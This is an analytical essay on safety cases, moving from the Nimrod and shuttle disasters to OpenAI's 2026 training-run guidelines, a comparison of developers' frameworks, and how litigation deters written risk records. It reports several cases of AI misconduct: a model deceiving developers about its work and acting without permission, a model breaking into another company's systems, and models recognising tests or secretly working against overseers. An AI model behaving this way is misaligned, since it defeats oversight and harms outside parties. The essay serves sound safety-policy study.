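A diagram can make the bias worse. Haddon-Cave points out that a GSN diagram starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe. He has seen drawings several yards long whose complexity gave false comfort, and he quotes Habli and Kelly's warning that such drawings can create an "illusion of truth".

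Confirmation bias may well explain why people who trusted the Nimrod accepted "Tolerable" so easily, but it doesn't explain why BAE hid the gaps or why QinetiQ signed reports it had not read. Changing the question authors have to answer would not have prevented either problem.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a related doubt about AI developers' safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is repeating a long-standing worry about paper safety.

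Their answer describes a well-made safety case, but the worry is about what people will write under pressure. A risk report has one advantage here, because a finding of high risk does not count as a failure. But a company that has already promised customers a release date has a reason to read either a safety case or a risk report generously. A collection of evidence also still needs an argument linking it to the decision.

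### Authors who know the system

The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The head of the RAF's Air Command, Sir Clive Loader, later said that any review had to involve them, because they knew most about how the aircraft operated and had the greatest personal interest in its safety. A senior railway inspector had made a similar point to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Senior executives told the inquiry they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

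Such people can correct a document that describes a system as it was designed rather than as it is after 30 years of wear. But they can also share the assumption that most needs questioning. Familiarity with the Nimrod led people to think it was safe anyway. NASA's staff knew the space shuttle as well as anyone, and they grew used to pieces of foam breaking off its fuel tank.

AI developers mostly write their own documents already, so they have less to gain from this remedy than the RAF had. They could still involve the staff who investigate misuse after release and see what customers do with a model. Sir Clive's point about personal interest applies less well to AI, because a Nimrod engineer might have had friends on the next flight, while an AI tester is usually no more exposed to the model's dangers than anyone else.

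### A written counter-argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* answers Leveson by saying that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. Kelly, whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, similarly says that a safety case needs one person skilled enough to build it and another skilled enough to challenge it, and that the second person is too often missing.

But people can record a problem and then explain it away. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the crew tested the cement barrier in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure would have stayed low if the barrier had held, but it rose each time. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", pressure from outside squeezing the pipe. They then ran a revised test on a different pipe and counted it as a pass.

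In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) define probative blindness as safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. They test for it by asking whether work that was supposed to provide new information about a danger left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. They studied only four cases, all chosen because something had gone wrong, so their study shows how probative blindness happens but not how common it is.

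The "Open" label on H73 was a kind of written objection, but it did no good because the project team could close it on its own authority, using a risk assessment that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate". For a counter-argument to be effective, therefore, the developer should also say before a test which result would count against the system, and someone other than the author should decide when an objection has been answered. If the author decides this, an author worried about a deadline or a future lawsuit can answer the weak objections at length and leave out the strong ones.

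### Reviewers who do not answer to the project

QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser, but it was advising the project team, which never properly appointed a safety adviser to audit the work. Lord Cullen's rail inquiry heard about a subtler problem from Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

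Much more independent reviewers can also miss a fault. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, its battery supplier drove a nail through one cell and concluded from that single documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Boeing's safety assessment put the chance of a cell giving off smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Boeing reviewed its suppliers' analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, reviewed Boeing's. In January 2013 two batteries failed within nine days of each other, when the 787s had flown only 52,000 hours in total. This was one failure every 26,000 hours, nearly 400,000 times the rate in the assessment. Rae and Alexander note that neither review found the wrong assumption about the cells.

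The reviewers came from different organisations but relied on the same test. Someone who repeated the test several times, or tried a different way of causing a short circuit, would have had a better chance of finding the fault. Similarly, an outside reviewer who reads only Heron's scores cannot tell whether the testers gave up too early. The reviewer needs access to the model and the original logs, with time to study them, and the power to delay a release. Statutory audits can help with access, and OpenAI's provisions for written dissent and vetoes address the power to delay.

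Haddon-Cave wanted the new regulator to own each aircraft's risk case, but it would then have been checking a document it was responsible for. The ministry accepted the proposal only in principle. By 2012, the commands that flew the aircraft managed the safety cases and the regulator audited them, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. That seems the better arrangement, although the panel also noted that the regulator had never been fully staffed since it opened in 2010.

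### A case for danger

Clymer and colleagues propose going further than a list of objections, with a rival risk case in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the military authorities had already rejected the idea. To support this, they cite a report by the Health Foundation, a British charity, and a paper by Rae and Alexander that is mainly about probative blindness.

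From the official record, however, the Ministry of Defence seems to have accepted much of the substance of Haddon-Cave's proposal but dropped the new label. He recommended a single risk case for each aircraft, and the defence secretary replied in 2009 that the new regulator would write rules for "platform risk cases". Two years later it had written them, under the title "Air system safety cases", and the audit panel marked the recommendation as completed. The ministry's current policy on risk assessment, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), still has a chapter on safety cases.

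The record also doesn't settle anything about the AI proposal, because Haddon-Cave and Clymer's team used the same term for different things. Haddon-Cave meant a safety case with a new name and a better focus. He defined it as "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, and an author looking for confirmation could write it in much the same frame of mind as before. Clymer's team wanted a second group to argue that the system is dangerous, and nothing in the ministry's response shows that it ever tried that.

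Such a team might have helped with the Nimrod. According to Army Technology, the head of the project team, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". A team told in 2004 to argue that the aircraft was dangerous could have started with that flaw, and would have had a reason to keep asking why H73 was still open.

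The rival team's job is harder with a general-purpose AI model, and so is judging its work. Because the team must argue that the model is dangerous, it has the opposite bias to the developer's, and it will nearly always find some harm the model could do if misused. It also needs as much access to the model as the developer's own staff. Its report is probably more useful as a source of specific objections for the developer to test than as one side of a debate for a regulator to judge.

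### Updates when facts change

Many of the safety cases that Haddon-Cave criticised sat on shelves and described aircraft as they had been when new. Regular updates alone may not keep a safety case from becoming a formality. On the space shuttle, repeated reviews made people less worried about debris. The original design requirements allowed no debris to come off the external fuel tank, but large amounts came off on the first flight, and the same piece of foam broke away on several later flights. Each time, reviewers closed the report and cleared the next flight.

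Before one flight in 2002, a report gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same area. The report left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of a loss as flights without one. Investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing that piece of foam on any flight. On the next mission, the foam struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return in February 2003, killing the seven people on board.

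NASA had many new facts, but it loosened its standard after each safe landing. Buhl and colleagues' list of events that would end a safety case guards against this only if the case lapses when one of them happens. If Heron's safety case lapses whenever users find a new jailbreak, and they find one every week, its staff will be tempted to decide that most jailbreaks don't count. They should have to justify any such change to whoever accepted the original risk, and the old limit should apply until they do.

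AI developers also have far less time than the RAF. The Nimrod safety case took almost four years to prepare, for an aircraft that had been flying for more than 30, whereas Heron's safety case lasts one year. A short document is easier to keep current, which is one practical reason to follow Haddon-Cave's advice on length.

### Do safety case regimes reduce accidents?

The evidence that safety cases work is weak. Supporters have mostly relied on theory and on what Habli, Hawkins and Alexander call "plausible, common-sense arguments". The three also say that hardly anyone has shown whether most other safety activities work either, because the effect is very hard to measure. The Health and Safety Executive had the same difficulty when it studied North Sea platforms.

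Serious accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show whether a safety regime works. Suppose an air force loses one aircraft every ten years on average, and a new regime then prevents every loss. Even under the old regime, the air force would have had a 37% chance of having no losses in a given decade. It would need about 30 years without a loss before the chance of such a record under the old regime fell to roughly 5%. By then it would be flying different aircraft on different missions. Accident rates can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety work. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Committee's Third Report of Session 2015–16* (2016) declined to rely on accident rates to judge its defence safety regulator, partly because they might fall if the forces simply did less.

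Case studies give better evidence that safety cases can fail. The Nimrod Review traced a particular hazard through a particular document to a particular loss, which strongly suggests that having a safety case is not enough. But no inquiry follows when a safety case's author notices a leaking pipe and someone repairs it, so published investigations probably make safety cases look worse than they are. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, still called them "invaluable" in 2017, though he had studied one failure in great detail and had no figures for the successes.

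Reform has not removed the problem. Nine years after the Military Aviation Authority opened as the new regulator, its *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) said people still used the term "safety case" inconsistently, which could lead to "confused, incoherent and ineffective safety management".

AI developers could produce better evidence fairly quickly, because they release models far more often than manufacturers introduce new aircraft. A developer could record what each safety case predicted, such as how long its safeguards would resist attack, and compare those predictions with what happened after release. It could also count how often writing a safety case led it to change a safeguard or delay a release. If that hasn't happened after a dozen releases, the company is probably producing paper safety. Outsiders can make these comparisons only if they get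 the records. On a podcast by the safety researchers Provan and Rae about the 2021 paper, one speaker remarked that people share safety case data only when they have to.

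## What do AI developers' safety documents contain today?

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A safety case written for release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not yet tried to release the model. On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for a document that its staff would write much earlier, before a major round of training starts or continues.

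### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can learn to score well by cheating, and if it can use a computer, its cheating may affect other people. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover what happens when OpenAI's staff or customers later use the model.

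*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the document has to cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, confines it and watches for misbehaviour. Suppose Heron's developer wants to spend six weeks training a successor. The safety case for selling Heron dealt with what customers could do with it, but one for the training run would deal with what the successor might do to other people's computers before it has any customers. The developer would also be writing about a model that doesn't exist yet, since by week six the successor should be more capable than anything the developer could test in week one. The safety case would probably need several revisions during the run.

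Once the safety case is ready, another team member writes a dissent that points out holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The separate assessment could be more useful than the list of holes. If the authors put the chance of an escape at one in a thousand and the dissenter puts it at one in twenty, readers of both will know that something important is still in dispute, even if the authors can reply to every objection. But the dissenter works for the same company as the authors and may be just as keen for the run to go ahead.

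The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. This is stricter than the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

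However, all three work near the top of the same company. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the guidelines but wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power did not sit at one level of management. The reporting lines may also be a problem. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If that is right, the head of safety might have to veto a run that a superior wants.

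OpenAI also wants to count safety in performance reviews. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives the leader a strong reason to read the document carefully, which the Nimrod project team did not do with BAE's reports. It also gives the leader a reason to prefer a document with few awkward passages, because a manager could hold them against the leader after an incident, much as a court could.

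Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check whether it is sound. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security hole, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once. This requirement is the closest the guidelines come to setting conditions under which a safety case lapses.

### How much risk is too much?

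The guidelines call for some fixed limits. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. If nobody answers an alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. A company could respect all these limits on particular warning signs without deciding how much danger to outsiders it is prepared to accept.

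In Sean Heelan's reading, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI assumed that its training must go ahead and promised to minimize incidents. Heelan thought this was the wrong starting point. He thought the public would expect OpenAI to guarantee that it would not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and to train only if it could keep that guarantee. If the guarantee made it hard to train well, he thought OpenAI was responsible for solving that problem.

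thezvi partly disagreed. If the possible damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay, and OpenAI did pay, some interference would be acceptable. If the damage could be catastrophic, the situation would potentially be very different. The disagreement is about the acceptance criterion, and each position would lead to a different document. Under Heelan's rule, the authors would have to argue that the model cannot get out at all. Under the alternative, they would have to estimate the worst damage it could do and show that the company could cover it, which seems at least as difficult for a model that can attack other people's computers.

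Three leaders with vetoes can make a sensible decision without a written overall limit, but each may apply a different private standard, and nobody could later tell whether they had relaxed it from one run to the next. NASA's reviewers relaxed their standard for foam loss on the shuttle in this way over successive flights.

### What counts as an incident, and who hears about it

For serious incidents, the guidelines call for an investigation into how the training produced the behaviour. Researchers might repeat part of the training with one element removed to see whether the behaviour still appears. Meanwhile, staff would receive regular updates and could apply to see the original records of what the model did. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and, after the investigation, publish the findings, a review of what went wrong and the changes it had made.

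The guidelines also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such records help investigators most when a model might try to hide what it did, but they also preserve evidence for anyone who later sues.

Above all, thezvi wanted to add a rule that an attempt counts as an incident even if something stops it. Suppose Heron's successor tries to reach a water company's server and a network block prevents it. If only harm counts, the staff may record this as a success for the block. Under thezvi's rule, they have to ask why the model tried and whether it would try again somewhere with a weaker block. Counting attempts gives whoever writes the next safety case much more information, but it also produces a longer list of incidents, which looks worse to a newspaper or a jury.

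He also had doubts about what he called the "enumeration pattern" in the guidelines' treatment of remaining risk, presumably because a list of dangers covers only those that somebody has thought of. He concluded that OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it carried out everything on its list, but that this would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

OpenAI hopes such documents will become safety cases, but says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In late September it was still putting the guidelines into practice internally and working on a framework to formalise them.

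### What OpenAI says is in force

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It described three stages. In the first, research, the model runs in sealed test environments. In the second, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and in the third, outsiders do. A model needs a safety review before each new stage, so there are now checks on the uses that the September guidelines left out.

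The November post is less definite about who makes the decision. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves the company free to skip the review, and an outsider can't tell from the post which decisions go to the group. This wording doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped the three vetoes.

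OpenAI's cancellation of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is better evidence that the reviews can change what the company does. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A company that wrote safety documents only for show would probably have explained those results away. But thezvi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A company would also hold back a model like that for commercial reasons, so the cancellation doesn't show that a written safety argument made the difference.

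OpenAI's pause in September is a clearer example of safety concerns stopping work. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured part of the network. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such a system matters to a written safety case because a promise to pause a run when the case fails is worth little if staff cannot do it quickly.

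The company's underlying standard is also changing. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented the revision as part of a general tightening, which it may well be. But "sufficiently" already gave the company a lot of discretion, and changing the rules as models reach the limits makes its decisions hard to compare. The framework that OpenAI published in May to meet its legal obligations also builds on the document it is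 rewriting.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better predictions.

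A shared scale would make it harder for a company to choose its own limit after seeing the results. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and the number depends on the text used, so companies would need to use the same text. They would also need to measure how well people can monitor a model at each level, and the argument in a safety case would have to focus on that.

### Comparing three developers

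OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set out in a policy how they intend to justify their decisions. The reports a company actually produces may be better or worse than its policy promises, but the policies do show where each company has kept discretion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for going ahead | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The benefits justify the risk that remains, with no fixed limit | An approved response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold |
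| Form of the argument | A safety case for each major training run | A risk report every three to six months, with an analysis of each threat | A safety case as one of its levels of protection |
| Who looks for flaws | A colleague who writes a dissent | Outside reviewers, in certain cases | A red team that tests the safety case |
| Who decides | Senior leaders, each with a veto over training runs | The chief executive and a designated safety officer, and sometimes the board and an oversight trust | Safety or compliance councils inside Google |

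The entries for Google DeepMind come partly from its earlier policy and partly from *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compared the companies' plans for dealing with models that pursue goals of their own. At the time, Google DeepMind required bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve the response plan. An alert threshold is useful because it forces somebody to act at a point chosen in advance. But it only determines when the company must write a plan, and the council still needs a standard for judging whether the plan is good enough.

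Anthropic's standard has changed more than the others. Its 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had reduced them to "acceptable levels". That wording sounds stricter than the 2026 test of benefits against risks, although "acceptable" is no more precise than "sufficiently". The 2026 test makes it easier for a worried author to tell the truth, but also easier for the company to go ahead despite the author's concerns.

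None of the three standards contains a number, or even a comparison as specific as Heron's. Two honest reviewers could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether the company had met any of the standards, and a critic would have trouble proving that a decision was reckless.

Anthropic's policy allows the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, which has little to do with Anthropic's own models. OpenAI made a related point in November when it cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. The county engineer would be reasoning in the same way if she kept a weak bridge open because drivers would otherwise use an equally weak one in the next county. She might be right, and it might even be a good reason, but the state of the other bridge is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, which her laboratory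 tests can't provide.

OpenAI announced in November that four external organisations would examine its work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their roles. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training the September guidelines cover. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

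Together, the assessors could find many of the defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety claim) that a safety case should answer. But some researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have narrower access than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### What outside graders measure

Several groups grade AI companies based on what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas, partly because it was relatively transparent and had a comparatively established safety framework. OpenAI ranked first in the sixth, risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

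OpenAI ranked first because it had a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. These strengths concern its evidence, so the grade is not a judgement on its arguments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. This is a sensible way to find out what the frameworks commit companies to, which matters more as legislators build reporting duties around them. However, a company could do well on these criteria and still write poor reports.

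Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on whether they disclose individual facts. For each question, its graders record what the company disclosed, whether that earned the point and why, and an example of an answer that would have earned it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, covers OpenAI's disclosures about o3 and o4-mini, two models that are now old. OpenAI earned the point on one of the first 29 questions, which are about training data and computing resources, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

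The reasons for the zeros are relevant to anyone writing a safety case, although these questions aren't about safety and a low score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's system card mentioned "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The graders gave no credit for this because it contained no substantive information about how the company processed its data. Their example of a good answer lists six steps in order, including removing duplicates and images of child abuse. Feakins and colleagues want a record of what a developer filtered out, which a sentence like OpenAI's doesn't provide.

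The graders also give the point to a company that cannot measure how much energy it used in training, if it says what information it lacks and why. In their sample answer for energy, they divide the total number of calculations in training, 5 × 10²⁵, by the number that a certain type of chip performs per megawatt-hour, 3.74 × 10²¹, and round the result from about 13,000 megawatt-hours to 10,000. The sample answer names the chip, so someone who knows that the company used a different one can correct the estimate.

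Similarly, a company that does not disclose what it pays for licensed data can get the point by saying that its contracts require secrecy. The graders recorded OpenAI's answer to that question as "Not disclosed". AI developers could follow this rule in their safety documents with almost no effort. Readers can judge the rest of a document much better if they know that something is missing and roughly why.

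### Missing science, haste or legal caution?

A safety document can lack detail for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. More research would help if nobody knows the missing information, and a slower schedule would help if the staff ran out of time. Neither would help much if someone knew the information and decided to leave it out.

Some of the gaps exist because the science needed to fill them has not been done yet. OpenAI gives this explanation for why its documents cannot match those of aviation, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little it knows. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, also warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make models follow human goals.

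Robinson is also well placed to judge whether AI developers are moving too fast. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped to draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* summarises an essay he published in the Atlantic in October 2026, after resigning. He said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI was not taking the necessary care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He objected to the company's habit of releasing systems first and strengthening safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

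Even if those 12 launches were spread evenly over his whole time at the company, there was one every three and a half months. An AI developer can reuse a lot of material from one model to the next, but the people who write these reports clearly have little time to commission new experiments when a test gives an odd result. The newsletter aidatumpoint quotes an internal memo in which OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the demands on safety kept growing. The newsletter is a weak source, but the quotation fits what Robinson describes.

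OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The September pause and the cancelled release support the second claim. OpenAI didn't say in its reply whether the people who wrote the safety reports had enough time. Robinson was criticising the company's culture in general, and the published summary of his essay doesn't identify a report that a deadline made worse.

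Legal caution is the hardest of the three to observe, but legal action against OpenAI gives developers' lawyers a clear reason to take more care over safety reports. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. According to thezvi, the motion cited OpenAI's own admissions, including that it provides a service "without fully knowing how it works". In November California sued OpenAI as well, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

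Lawyers aren't necessarily responsible for what is missing. OpenAI's leaders have continued to make alarming statements in public. Two months after the Florida motion, Altman and Brockman warned that even a well-designed system could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. If fear of lawsuits were the main influence on what OpenAI publishes, the company could easily have cut that warning. Lawyers may worry more about specific admissions, such as a named tester's opinion that a named test was inadequate. The clearest sign of legal caution in the three companies' policies is Anthropic's footnote about withholding confidential material from outside reviewers.

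OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used to train o3 or roughly how long the training took. It knew both figures and could easily have written them down, so neither missing science nor haste can explain the omission. The company may have wanted to keep the figures from competitors, or from lawyers in copyright cases who might use them to learn about the training data, but we can't tell which from the omission alone.

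Suppose Heron's published report says that the model failed every exercise after ten attempts at each, but doesn't say whether ten attempts were enough. If the science needed to determine that is missing, the staff don't know either, and their private files have the same gap. If the staff were in a hurry, the files may contain a plan for a hundred attempts and a message about the launch date. If a lawyer removed a sentence about whether ten were enough, an earlier draft still has it. But a tester who expects a lawsuit may never write down that ten attempts were too few, and then the files look the same as they would if nobody knew.

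## Why does the risk of a lawsuit make developers write less?

Suppose that two weeks before the launch, one of Heron's testers emails her manager that ten attempts at each exercise are too few, and that Heron might well succeed with a hundred. The manager thanks her and the launch goes ahead. Five months later, a man with no training uses Heron to break into a water company's control system, and 40,000 people lose their water supply for a week. The water company sues the developer for negligence.

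### How one email changes a lawsuit

The email lets the water company prove that somebody at the developer foresaw the danger and told a person who might have delayed the launch. Without it, the water company would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have seen the danger. Its expert would criticise the tests, and the developer's expert would testify that ten attempts were normal at the time.

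The water company gets the email through discovery. Its lawyers learn from it how many attempts the testers made, which they might never have thought to ask. They also get a date, the names of two people to question under oath, and a cheap precaution that the developer could have taken.

The email can also increase the damages. A developer that never thought about the number of attempts was careless at most, but if its manager read the warning and launched anyway, the jury may find that the developer consciously disregarded a danger and can then add punitive damages.

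The manager may have had good reasons. Perhaps testers sent him 60 warnings that spring and 59 were false alarms, but the jury will focus on the other one. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how likely it had looked beforehand. The psychologist Reid Hastie and the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that this bias makes juries bad at setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that their research failed to make the case for changing the law. Even if he is right, the developer's lawyers have to allow for the possibility that a jury will be biased. Most lawsuits settle before trial, for a sum that depends on what each side expects a jury to do.

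*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that companies therefore have a "perverse incentive" to suppress written records of danger. It quotes advice that lawyers wrote for the legal website FindLaw, in which an engineer notices a possible design flaw and emails his supervisor. He thinks he is being useful, but the lawyers warn that his "lack of legal knowledge" may implicate the company in a later lawsuit. They treat the email as the mistake, although the flaw would be just as dangerous without it.

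Casper and his co-authors think the incentive reverses when the law requires such records and outsiders can examine them. A company can then no longer protect itself by staying silent, so it is better off dealing with the dangers it has recorded. Their claims about companies without such duties are mostly predictions from incentives, supported by the FindLaw advice and one court case about a car, *Grimshaw v. Ford*.

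### What the Pinto memo was

In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, a teenager who was severely burned when another car rear-ended the Ford Pinto he was riding in. The judge cut the sum to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

Many people remember the case for a memo in which Ford supposedly calculated that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the car. Mother Jones (1977) printed the figures. Ford's staff estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million vehicles would have cost about $137 million.

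Ford's calculation was about fuel leaks in the rollover test of a federal safety standard, as its heading shows, and not about the Pinto. Grimshaw's car had been hit from behind, and the 12.5 million vehicles in the calculation included 1.5 million light trucks. Ford had prepared the figures for the road-safety regulator, and the trial judge refused to admit them in support of punitive damages. Even specialists have kept mistaking the calculation for an analysis of the Pinto. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun wrote in 2000 that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an $11 alteration to each Pinto.

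Ford's crash tests did it more damage in court. The appeal judges pointed to evidence that the tests had shown Ford how vulnerable the Pinto's fuel tank was, and that Ford had put off inexpensive improvements. The tests also came up when Indiana prosecuted Ford over a later Pinto crash. The jury acquitted Ford, but Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the trial, describes a steady release of damaging publicity about the test results and says the court moved the trial some fifty miles because of possible local prejudice.

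The crash tests are the closer comparison for an AI developer, since most of a safety case consists of test results and what staff thought of them. But the myth about the memo may have influenced companies too. A company lawyer who believes that one page of arithmetic cost Ford $125 million will warn engineers against writing anything similar, even if the jury didn't rely on it.

### Mock jurors and companies that had analysed a risk

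Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish a company for having studied a danger. He asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. Versions of the scenario differed in whether the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand and, if so, how. In some, the company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent, much as government agencies do when they write regulations.

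The participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done such an analysis. According to the abstract of *Corporate Risk Analysis*, even a sound analysis did not make punishment less likely, and companies that put a higher value on a life received larger penalties.

Economists estimate the value of a life in these calculations from the risks people accept. Suppose 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a yearly death risk of one in 10,000. Together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) uses this example to explain the $9.1 million value that the US Department of Transportation then applied to its own rules. A company that chooses a higher value will find more safety measures worth paying for. In the Ford calculation, the benefits of the $11 change would have exceeded its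 cost at any value above about $690,000 per death. But Viscusi's mock jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for their own sums, so they awarded more against a company that valued lives more highly.

Viscusi's later work adds some qualifications. *Punitive Damages* reports two further experiments in which the size of the award depended on how lawyers presented the analysis at trial. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. The jurors' mistakes in applying negligence rules were particularly large for unlikely accidents with very heavy losses, which is how most people would describe an AI catastrophe.

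These were mostly individuals reading a short description, while real jurors hear evidence for days or weeks and then deliberate. Deliberation may not help the company much, though. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviewed a book by Viscusi and others that reported some twenty experiments. One of the book's main findings was that deliberation made awards both larger and more variable. MacCoun thought Viscusi's result should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy.

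Something similar happened in a real case in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of changing the design.

Viscusi's experiments apply only partly to AI. The companies in them had put a price on a life and then decided against a safety measure, and the price may have offended jurors more than the companies' knowledge of the risk. Heron's tester didn't put a price on anything, but an email like hers is still evidence that the company knew of the risk. The experiments don't show how much more a jury would award because of such an email, or what a jury would do if the company had acted on the warning.

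### General Motors' list of words

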